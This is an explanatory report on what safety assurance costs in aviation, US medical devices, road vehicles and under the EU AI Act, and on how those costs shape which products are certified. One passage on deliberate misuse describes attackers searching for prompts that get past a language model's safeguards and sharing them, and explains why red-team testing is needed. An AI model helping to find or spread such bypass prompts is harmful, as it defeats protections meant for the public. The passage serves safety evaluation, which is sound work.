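# The cost of safety assurance and its effect on which AI systems are deployed

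## Assurance, certification and the three industries compared

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft makers, medical device companies and car manufacturers have done this for decades. It takes staff, tests, outside reviewers and time, and a company that finds it too expensive can often sell a similar product under another description, or to buyers for whom nobody requires the evidence. Anyone who writes safety rules therefore has to ask which products developers will pay to prove safe, which they will sell another way, and which they will never sell.

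Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could justify decisions such as a release with safety cases, documents that other safety-critical industries already use. Frontier developers have little experience with such demands, while the aviation, medical device and road vehicle industries have a great deal, under rules that differ on who decides, when, and on what evidence.

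### The terms

A toy company buys assurance when it pays a laboratory to test whether a toddler could pull the eyes off a teddy bear. Its assurance cost is everything it gives up to get that assurance, including time lost to delay.

Certification, or approval, is a formal decision by an authority or independent body that a product meets a safety requirement. A building inspector who approves a new lift before tenants use it has certified it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the authority can act afterwards if the product does not. The CE mark on a European kettle is usually a declaration of this sort, printed by the manufacturer without an official checking the kettle first.

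An American pharmacy sells products through both certified and uncertified channels. Prescription drugs go through a certified channel, which requires certification before sale, while vitamin pills go through an uncertified channel, which does not. An uncertified channel can still be legal and regulated. Vitamin companies, for example, must label their bottles truthfully and may not sell contaminated pills.

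A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. An engineer writes a small safety case when a landlord asks whether a balcony can hold twenty people. The engineer gives the load, the calculations and the condition of the steel, explains why these are enough to conclude that the balcony will hold, and states that the conclusion would change if someone installed a hot tub.

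### Aviation

In aviation, the regulator approves products before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and a separate authorization for equipment that meets one of its published minimum standards, called Technical Standard Orders (TSOs). The FAA considers software as part of the aircraft or equipment it runs in and does not issue a separate certificate for it.

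That software is usually assessed against DO-178C, a guidance document that the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way of showing compliance and lets applicants propose another. Applicants who choose DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the relevant software level and produce records that demonstrate this. EASA, the European regulator, uses the same guidance. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the guidance as consisting of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence.

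How many objectives apply depends on what would happen if the software failed. As Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains, developers assign the system to one of five failure categories, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", and each category has a matching level from A to E. The software company Wind River describes the consequences in Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* roughly as follows:

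- Level A (catastrophic): failure may kill people and destroy the aircraft.
- Level B (hazardous): failure badly impairs safety, performance or the crew's ability to operate the aircraft, and may cause serious or fatal injuries.
- Level C (major): failure significantly cuts the safety margin or adds to the crew's workload, with discomfort or minor injuries possible.
- Level D (minor): failure slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly adds to the workload.
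- Level E (no effect): failure makes no difference to safety.

Wind River counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 62 at Level C, so moving from Level A to Level B removes only two. The requirement for independence changes more between levels, because at the higher levels someone other than the author must verify much more of the work.

The required level depends on what the software does in a particular installation, so code that passed for one installation may not be good enough for another. The FAA circular's conversion table for older software, for example, allows a program that met Level 2 of an earlier edition of the standard to be used where Level B, C or D is required, but not where Level A is required.

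The circular covers type-certificated aircraft and TSO equipment. Amateur-built aircraft have no type certificate and fly in the United States under an "experimental" certificate. Their owners can fit most instruments even if the maker has not gone through this process. These aircraft are the main legal market for uncertified avionics (onboard electronics).

### Medical devices in the United States

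The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices by type. It recognizes about 1,700 generic types, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*, and assigns each to one of three classes based on risk. The types are narrow enough that daily-wear and extended-wear soft contact lenses count as two (Rogers, 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*).

Devices in every class are subject to the FDA's general controls, which require the company to register its facility, list its devices, follow good manufacturing practice and label the product properly. Class II adds special controls, which are requirements specific to the device type. Class III devices, which sustain life, are surgically implanted, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, need premarket approval (PMA). The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes PMA as the most stringent type of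 submission. The company must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, meaning what the company says it is for.

Most Class II devices, and some in Class I, take a different route called the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, in intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, test performance. Because the evidence is comparative, the strength of a 510(k) clearance depends largely on what the FDA knew about the predicate. Rogers reports that in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged the route insufficient to assure safety. The 510(k) is still certification, because the company cannot sell the device until the agency has agreed.

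A markedly new device has no predicate, so it goes into Class III by default, even if its risks turn out to be modest. Since 1997, its maker has been able to request Class I or II through the FDA's De Novo process by showing that general or special controls are enough. The FDA can also move a whole device type to a lower class as experience with it accumulates.

Some types of medical device need no premarket submission. The FDA gives the example of the elastic bandage, which a company may sell without prior clearance as long as it stays within the limits of the exemption. General controls still apply, and registration with the agency does not amount to approval. Companies have a wider way around the rules because a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device. A company that presents a wristband as a fitness aid may avoid the device rules altogether.

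### Road vehicles

Nobody approves an ordinary American car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) states that it does not pre-approve new vehicles or new vehicle technologies. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency instead buys new cars from dealers, to test what a customer would get, and sends them to independent laboratories. A failure starts an investigation that can end in a recall. The agency can also order a recall over a dangerous defect that no standard covers.

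Manufacturers do not have to repeat the government's tests. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-standing position that the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own compliance testing. SEMA's *Federal Regulation Aftermarket Parts*, guidance from a trade association for makers of car accessories, says that a manufacturer needs a reasonable basis for its declaration, which can include engineering analysis or computer simulation. It adds that the standards do not cover most aftermarket products.

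By the definitions above, the ordinary American car market is an uncertified channel with binding standards. A manufacturer needs permission only when a vehicle will not meet those standards. NHTSA can grant temporary exemptions, usually for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and it runs a separate program for research and demonstration vehicles. A company can therefore add self-driving software to a car that meets every existing standard and sell it without asking the agency, but it has had to seek an exemption to remove the brake pedal. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive.

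The European Union uses type approval. Designated testing bodies, known as technical services, check a new vehicle type, and a national authority approves it before sale. In Germany, that authority is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, according to VDA's *EU Typgenehmigung*. One approval is valid throughout the union without further tests, according to the European Commission's *Technical harmonisation*. A Commission review in 2013 still found non-compliant and unsafe automotive products on the market, and the overhaul that followed in 2018 required member states to make regular spot checks on vehicles already on sale. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic now test cars after sale, but only European regulators must also approve them beforehand.

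SAE International, an engineering society, classifies cars that steer and brake for themselves by how person and machine divide the driving. The practical distinction is whether the person or the machine must watch the road.

- At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in when the system errs.
- At Level 3 the system watches the road while it is driving, and a person must be ready to take over on request. China's 2026 standard, as the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarizes it, also requires the car to carry out a minimum-risk maneuver if that person does not respond.
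- At Level 4 the system does all the driving within stated limits, such as one city or fair weather, and needs no human to rescue it. Level 5 removes the limits.

Covington distinguishes driver assistance, which includes Level 2 and is not designed to perform the entire driving task, from automated driving systems, such as those at Level 4. The level depends on the role the manufacturer's design gives the person, so two cars with similar cameras and computers can fall into different categories.

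| | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Lawful uncertified channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and avionics | Aviation authority | Before sale for certified aircraft | Records showing that each objective for the software level is met | Amateur-built and other experimental aircraft |
| US medical devices | FDA | Before sale, unless the type is exempt | Similarity to a predicate (510(k)) or scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness (PMA) | Exempt device types; products with no medical intended use |
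| US road vehicles | Manufacturer; NHTSA can overrule it | Manufacturer before sale, NHTSA after | Any reasonable basis, such as tests, analysis or simulation | Ordinary sale under self-certification; most aftermarket parts |
| EU road vehicles | National approval authority | Before sale, with spot checks after | Checks by a technical service | Narrow: approval is optional for some vehicles built for sites such as quarries and ports |

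### Why a safety case is not a checklist

The American brake standard requires a car to stop within a set distance. NHTSA points out, in a passage that Covington quotes, that the standard does not address whether the brakes come on "appropriately given a specific driving scenario". This omission hardly matters when a human is driving, because the driver is responsible for braking if a child is in the road, but a driverless car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for the child.

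Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The claim must be about outcomes. A developer can cite compliance with a standard or use of the best available tests as evidence, but still has to explain why that evidence shows the risk is acceptable. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a persuasive argument that it is safe. DO-178C is closer to a checklist, because meeting every objective shows how carefully a team built the software, and only indirectly how often it will fail.

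Safety cases spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in these industries had assured safety by following design rules, and critics argued that a company could follow every rule without examining its system as a whole. Carmakers are already familiar with safety cases. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, requires one.

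Vehicle regulation has since adopted the method for automated driving. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it once it is on the road. The draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. No single track test could show that a system meets this benchmark. In the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs explains that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail criteria.

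The United States voted for these rules, but they have no force there until NHTSA writes its own. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) points out that any federal vehicle standard must state its requirements in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle passes. Adapting the rules may be difficult, because a duty to make a convincing argument is hard to write in that form.

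There is also a dispute about whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues, who favor the approach, concede that little empirical evidence exists either way, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Critics say that a good safety case is very hard to write and just as hard to review, so a weak one gives false comfort. Finding a gap in an argument takes a reviewer who understands the system nearly as well as its developer does, whereas an inspector with a checklist can see which item is missing. Buhl and colleagues list the shortage of such reviewers as an obstacle to using safety cases for frontier AI.

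## What assurance costs and why more confidence costs more

A developer pays for assurance in five ways. Its engineers record how they designed and checked the product (process evidence), they test it, outsiders review the work, the authority or assessor charges fees, and the developer waits for permission to sell.

Part of this cost is fixed, because a company sets up its procedures for tracking requirements, reviewing code and logging faults once and reuses them for later products. EASA, for example, lets an avionics company reuse a software process from the previous edition of DO-178C in new projects if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software at the same level or a higher one. Other costs grow with the product, because each new function needs its own requirements, reviews and tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Estimating the effort and cost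 of a DO-254 program* names three things that drive the cost of certifying avionics hardware: the assurance level, the complexity of the design, and whether the company already has a certified quality system. A newcomer therefore pays more than an established company to certify the same product.

Fees are often flat, but the cost of delay depends on the company, which has to keep paying its staff even when it has nothing to sell.

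### Aviation software

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, published an estimate in 2009 of the cost of certifying equipment for a new aeronautical communications system. The estimate includes ranges for how many lines of code one person completes in a day, based on industry experience with the previous edition of DO-178C. Dividing 100,000 lines by those rates gives the person-days needed for a program of that size.

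| Software level | Lines per person per day | Person-days for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | 3 to 12 | 8,300 to 33,300 |
| B (hazardous) | 8 to 20 | 5,000 to 12,500 |
| C (major) | 15 to 40 | 2,500 to 6,700 |
| D (minor) | 25 to 64 | 1,600 to 4,000 |

At 220 working days a year, the program would take 38 to 152 person-years at Level A and 7 to 18 at Level D. These figures include design and coding as well as assurance. The gap between levels is a better guide to the cost of assurance, but an imperfect one, because software that can crash an aircraft may also be harder to write. Other cost models in the same EUROCONTROL document give lower figures.

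At least one finished project falls inside the Level A range. A Brazilian team spent 270,560 hours on about 170,000 lines of fly-by-wire software, which carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. That is about five lines per eight-hour day. The project took 54 months. The estimate from a standard formula that makes no allowance for DO-178C was about 31 months, but for a smaller program of 140,000 lines.

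Vendors also quote prices. Avionics' *DO-178C* reports a figure from the software company Real-Time Innovations of around $100 per line "in some cases", or $10 million for 100,000 lines. At EUROCONTROL's productivity range for Level A, that is $300 to $1,200 per person-day, so the figure is not absurd. But Real-Time Innovations sells software with a finished package of Level A evidence, which looks more attractive the more expensive it seems to produce such evidence in-house. It is also unclear which level and project the figure applies to, and whether it includes writing the code.

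Solcept, a Swiss engineering firm, gives 400 to 2,500 hours per 1,000 lines for Levels A and B together, and 125 to 500 for Levels C and D. At eight hours a day, 125 hours per 1,000 lines is exactly 64 lines a day and 400 hours is exactly 20, which are EUROCONTROL's top rates for Levels D and B. The two sets of figures may well have a common origin, in which case they are one estimate and Solcept's figures don't independently support EUROCONTROL's.

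Sources also disagree about which step between levels adds the most cost. AFuzion, which sells DO-178C training and consulting, calls it a myth that software cost rises most between Level B and Level A. But in the EUROCONTROL ranges, that step adds 3,300 to 20,800 person-days to the example program, more than any other. Data from completed projects could settle the disagreement, but companies rarely publish it.

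### Medical devices

The best-known cost figures for American medical devices come from a survey by Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) searched the peer-reviewed literature for estimates of the cost of any part of the premarket approval process and found only two studies, one of which was this survey.

Makower and colleagues collected answers from 204 companies, most of them small, early-stage firms with a single product family. The median company had 33 employees. Taking a device from concept to 510(k) clearance cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-dependent or FDA-related stages. For premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, the average was $94 million, including $75 million for those stages.

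The survey's totals were calculated by multiplying the number of months each company reported spending in each stage of development by the amount it reported spending per month. The FDA-related figure therefore includes everything a company spent during the FDA-related stages, whether or not the agency had asked for it. Clinical trials are a large part of that spending, and a company with a new heart valve would have to run some trials even without the approval requirement, because surgeons would not implant an untested valve. So $75 million is an upper estimate of what the requirement added to these companies' costs.

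The sample also leans toward expensive cases. The invitations went out through a device manufacturers' association, a venture capital association and state industry groups, all with an interest in lighter regulation. About a fifth of the roughly 1,000 companies the survey was meant to represent answered, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply, though some companies with complaints stayed away, saying they feared retribution from the FDA. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but did not assess the method. Makower and colleagues infer from the size of the figures that respondents were mostly working on novel devices that needed clinical data. The $24 million figure can't be assumed to apply to each of the roughly 3,000 products the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2009, because many were modest changes to familiar devices.

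The survey is more useful on delay. Each month in review cost the average company more than $520,000 for a 510(k) and $740,000 for premarket approval. Respondents reported 54 months from first contact with the FDA, before clinical trials, to premarket approval. The FDA's own figure of about nine months starts at filing, after the trials. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first device of a new type takes longer to approve than later devices of that type.

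The same companies reported 11 months to approval in Europe for equivalent products. Makower and colleagues argue that American patients gained nothing from the wait, because no information suggested that European patients had come to harm. The absence of such information is weak evidence of safety unless someone was collecting it. The survey measured what companies spent but not the harm that the FDA's requirements prevented, so it cannot show whether the money was well spent.

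Fees are small by comparison. For the year that began in October 2026, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists a fee of $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for premarket approval. A company that qualifies as a small business pays a quarter of either fee. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports that 51% of companies that submitted a 510(k) in the 2025 fiscal year qualified. Even the full fee for premarket approval is less than one month of delay cost the average company in the 2010 survey. A government would therefore save small companies more money by deciding sooner than by cutting fees further.

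### AI systems under the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or decides who gets a place at a school. Developers do not have to meet these duties yet, so all cost figures for the act are forecasts. A regulation published on July 24, 2026 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

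Most of them go back to the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the research institute CEPS carried out with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone in late 2020. It covers five requirements: training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Meeting all five would cost €29,277 a year for an average system worth €170,000, or about 17% of its value.

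The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* started from the same estimates but arrived at only €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because a competent developer would check anyway that its product works. It assigned the €7,764 for human oversight to the organization using the system. It cut the remaining €10,800 or so by about a third to exclude other work that developers would do without the law. Any estimate of assurance cost depends on a similar judgment about what a careful company would have done without being required to, and here that judgment changes the estimate by a factor of four.

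Proving compliance to an outside body costs extra, and the fixed costs are largest here. The study describes a company with 100 employees and no quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing, checking and correcting products. Setting one up, having it audited and bringing one AI product through assessment would cost the company €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year afterwards. Only €13,000 to €37,500 of the initial sum is for the product itself, so if the company put ten similar products through the same system, the average initial cost would fall to between €31,000 and €67,000 per product.

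Small companies pay more per employee in this calculation. The study assumes, without having measured it, that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed, and it scales the rest with the number of employees. On that assumption, a company with 50 employees pays €216,000 to £319,000 in the first year, about four-fifths as much as a company twice its size.

The other inputs are not much more reliable. The quality-system figures came from one expert on health software at Philips, Koen Cobbaert, who based them on medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic available. Most workshop participants thought the study's hourly wage of €32 was too low for AI specialists. They also did not endorse its €10,000 allowance for testing, because there were no common procedures for testing AI systems. The study calls delayed market entry a major cost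 but does not estimate it.

The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the 17% estimate to all AI spending and concluded that the act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that only about 10% of systems would count as high-risk, that companies already do some of the required work, and that only companies without a quality system would pay its full cost.

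Outside review may cost more than the study's estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 for an assessor to review one product's documentation. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list from a certification company that was still seeking authorization to do this work, gives a rate of €4,356 a day with a three-day minimum, or at least €13,068 before any small-company discount. BSI also offers a "dedicated" review, which the customer can schedule more predictably, at €10,925 a day. Some customers are evidently willing to pay two and a half times as much for a reliable date. These prices are for ordinary high-risk systems, and auditing the developer of a frontier model is a much larger job.

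### How much confidence a clean test buys

An engineer who tests 300 kettles and finds no faults can be 95% confident that at most about one in 100 will fail. The calculation behind this estimate explains much of the cost of assurance.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be an unlikely piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

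(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that they are rarer than one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, even though the product is the same and may already have been that safe.

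Assurance is expensive mainly because the failure the developer has to rule out is rare. Raising the confidence level adds less to the cost. Going from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in 3/n to 4.6, which requires about 50% more testing. A failure during the test has a similar effect, since one failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

A company with few customers has to do as much of this testing as one with many. For example, a manufacturer that expects to sell 50 aircraft needs as many failure-free hours as one that expects to sell 5,000.

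### A billion flight hours and 275 million miles

Aviation regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule above, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation to demonstrate this by testing. A thousand copies of the system, running day and night, would take more than 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether a cleverer method could avoid this. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered models that predict future reliability from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs, and concluded that these still need far too much testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. If three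 versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and did so independently, two would almost never fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and proving that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take an impossible number of tests.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate. For that person, if a system has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another 100,000 is about one in 100. Someone who wants to be confident about a billion hours needs either a clean record of about that length or very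 strong reasons, before testing begins, to believe the system is safe.

Cars are allowed to fail more often, so showing that they are safe enough takes less testing, but still a lot. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

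Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries. A developer can therefore learn early whether its cars hurt people less often than human drivers do, but then has to argue that deaths follow the same pattern. That is plausible, but the argument can fail if the cars make rare, severe mistakes that a human would not.

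Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, up from 127 million the previous September. At that pace, the total will pass 275 million miles within the year. That figure looked close to unattainable in 2016, but passing it will not settle how the cars' death rate compares with the national one. Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities with mild weather, while the national rate includes deaths on rural highways and icy roads. Waymo has also changed its software many times, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each version that behaves differently.

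The required mileage also depends on what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Counting that death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The human death rate includes crashes in which a driver was hit while stopped, which is a reason to count this one, although leaving it out seems fair because the Waymo car wasn't moving.

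### Why aviation relies on process evidence

Since nobody can test for 3 billion hours, aviation regulators examine how the company wrote the software. Under DO-178C, a team traces each requirement to the code that implements it, has that code reviewed, and shows that tests have exercised its structure. The standard assigns no failure rate to any software level, and regulators rely on the judgment that such careful work leaves few dangerous errors. Even at the slow end of the Level A range, 100,000 lines take about 33,000 person-days, which is practical compared with centuries of testing.

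The EU cost study reports that assessors for medical devices in Europe do not offer to examine a software product type by itself, because of the time, the cost and a lack of expertise. Instead, they audit the company's quality system and review the product's documentation.

A known weakness of process evidence is that it checks software against its requirements, so if a requirement is wrong, careful work reproduces the mistake. In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway, touching down on one main wheel first. The designers had wanted to prevent reverse thrust and the spoilers from operating in flight, so they made reverse thrust depend on weight on both main wheels, and the spoilers on either that or fast-spinning wheels. The software worked as specified, but reverse thrust and the spoilers came on about nine seconds late, the aircraft ran off the end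 of the runway, and two people died.

### Learned systems and deliberate misuse

Process evidence is even weaker for neural networks. In conventional software, a reviewer can find the lines that apply the brakes and compare them with the requirement. A network that recognizes pedestrians runs the same arithmetic on every image, and what it recognizes depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. A single photograph can run all of the code, so code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly a program has been tested, is almost useless. A developer can still document where the training data came from and how it was chosen, but nobody has shown that good records lead to low failure rates.

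The EU study records that some respondents to the Commission's public consultation on AI said the amount of training data makes it practically impossible to assess an algorithm's quality. They also said that developers often cannot reproduce results from a system that keeps changing. Companies have an interest in calling a requirement impossible, but the difficulty is real, and it pushes developers back toward statistical testing, which requires enormous numbers of trials.

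A further problem for general-purpose AI models is that the 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that failures occur at random. Unlike pedestrians, who do not study a car's software for ways to go undetected, people who want a language model to help them with a crime try different wordings until one works, then reuse it and share it.

Suppose that one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. A developer that tries a million random prompts will probably see no failures and can truthfully report a 95% upper bound of about three failures per million random prompts. That bound doesn't apply to a determined attacker who searches for a prompt that works. Once the attacker finds one, it will succeed nearly every time, including for everyone who copies it.

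Testing against misuse therefore has to imitate the search, so the developer hires skilled people to attack the model and reports how much effort they needed. This costs more than random testing and gives a weaker conclusion, because one team's failure to break the model in a fixed number of hours doesn't show what a larger or more patient team would find. The EU study allowed for about 30 hours of outside security work per AI system. That may be enough for software that ranks job applications, but not for a model that thousands of people will try to break.

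### Evidence that only deployment supplies

Waymo accumulated most of its 200 million miles by carrying paying passengers, which helped cover the cost and put the cars among real drivers, cyclists and roadworks. Driving that far purely as a test program would have been prohibitively expensive. Similarly, a chatbot with 100 million daily users, each starting one conversation a day, handles 3 million conversations in less than an hour.

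The best evidence about rare failures therefore often arrives only after the decision it would have informed. A regulator that requires statistical proof before release may be asking for evidence that only release can produce. But if it requires no evidence, the public become the test subjects. A driverless fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill about three people over the 275 million miles needed to find out how safe it is.

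Developers can reduce that risk by expanding in steps. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a clean record supports roughly the same amount of further use, so a company with a million clean miles has some basis for the next million and very little for the next 100 million. Robotaxi companies began with a trained person behind the wheel, then removed that person in part of one city, and later added more streets and cities. Medical device regulators can also approve a product and require further studies while patients use it. But Makower and colleagues complained that the FDA increasingly wanted large clinical studies before approval, when it had once been willing to accept them afterwards.

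Deployment only helps if someone notices the failures. A car crash leaves wreckage, a police report and usually an insurance claim. A chatbot that helps someone plan a poisoning may leave only a log entry that nobody reads, and if the person runs the model on their own computer, the developer has no log.

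## How a developer chooses between certified and uncertified sale

The maker of a wristband that detects irregular heartbeats can ask the FDA to clear it as a medical device, or drop the heart claims and sell it next month as a fitness tracker. Clearance costs money and time, but cardiologists may then recommend the wristband and patients may pay more for it. The company can put a value on each route. Certified sale is worth

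p × e^(−rT) × Rc − F

where:

- p is the chance that the authority approves the product
- T is the delay in years
- r is the discount rate, which reflects how much less the company values a dollar it receives later
- Rc is the profit from the approved product, valued on the day of approval and after paying for any harm it causes
- F is what the company spends on assurance (delay is part of assurance cost too, but the formula counts it through T)

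Selling without certification earns the company a profit of Ru, also after paying for harm. The company chooses whichever of certified and uncertified sale is more profitable, and doesn't sell if both would lose money.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's device has an 80% chance of approval after 10 months and would then earn $60 million. The discount rate is 10% a year and assurance costs $24 million. Waiting 10 months reduces the value of the profit by about 8%, so certified sale is worth 0.8 × 0.92 × $60 million − $24 million, or about $20.2 million. If the company could earn $22 million without approval, it would sell the device uncertified. It would seek approval only if assurance cost less than about $22.2 million.

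The cost and the delay are 510(k) averages that Rogers takes from the survey by Makower and colleagues. The other numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Certified sale ($ million) | Uncertified sale ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 22.0 | Sell uncertified |
| Both markets twice as large | 64.3 | 44.0 | Certify |
| Both markets half as large | −1.9 | 11.0 | Sell uncertified |
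| Approved market half as large, no uncertified buyers | −1.9 | 0 | Do not sell |
| Delay of 4 months | 22.4 | 22.0 | Certify |
| Delay of 2 years | 15.3 | 22.0 | Sell uncertified |
| Uncertified product earns only $10 million | 20.2 | 10.0 | Certify |

Market size matters because profits grow with it while the fixed cost F stays the same. The company would certify if both markets were 9% larger, or if the delay were cut to five months. In practice, a shorter wait also saves running costs, which the survey puts at $520,000 for each month in review. With these savings included, the company would certify if the FDA decided a little over two months sooner.

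The example assumes that a rejected product is worthless. If the company could still sell it uncertified after a refusal, the certified route would be worth about $4 million more and would become the better choice. Whether it could do so depends on whether the refusal scares off buyers or draws the regulator's attention to the uncertified version. F should also exclude any testing the company would do on either route. If as little as $2 million of the $24 million is for such testing, and the $22 million doesn't already allow for it, the company should certify.

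### Dropped products and relabelled products

A higher assurance cost keeps some products off the market and leads developers to sell others uncertified. With the odds and delay in the example, a product has to earn at least $32.6 million after approval to cover $24 million of assurance. A pacemaker for newborns might never earn that much, and the company would then drop it because nobody could lawfully sell it without approval.

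A company with a good uncertified alternative avoids certification by changing the product's description, removing a function or finding other buyers. This can happen even in a large market. If a product would earn $200 million with approval and $190 million without it, the company will sell it uncertified even if assurance is free, because the delay and the risk of refusal reduce the expected value of certified sale to about $147 million.

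A regulator that only counts applications can't tell these cases apart, though they affect the public very differently. The newborns go without a pacemaker, while people use the wristband without anyone having checked how often it misses an irregular heartbeat.

The formula also suggests that companies are more likely to certify a product with a large market, provided that approval adds enough to profit. A narrow function makes certification more likely too, because failure is easier to define for a device that only measures blood pressure than for one that offers general health advice. Similarity to an approved product reduces the cost and delay of certification and improves the odds of approval, most obviously under the 510(k) route.

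Frequent updates make certification less attractive. If a product needs two updates a year for five years, and each costs $1 million to recertify, the certified route in the example is worth nearly $6 million less. The company might respond by selling the product uncertified or by updating it less often.

Certification costs less when a human is responsible for the outcome. If a radiologist checks every scan a program marks as suspicious, the developer has less to prove about the program alone and may face fewer liability claims. But having the radiologist may also qualify the program for lighter rules, which makes selling it uncertified more attractive.

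None of these traits guarantees safety. A program that its developer fixes every week may well be safer than one that has gone three years without changes because recertification is expensive.

### Approval as an entry cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic argument that approval keeps useful products off the market. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, Congress strengthened the FDA's control over new drugs. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, Peltzman's 1973 study found that the new rules halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without making ineffective drugs less common. He estimated the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

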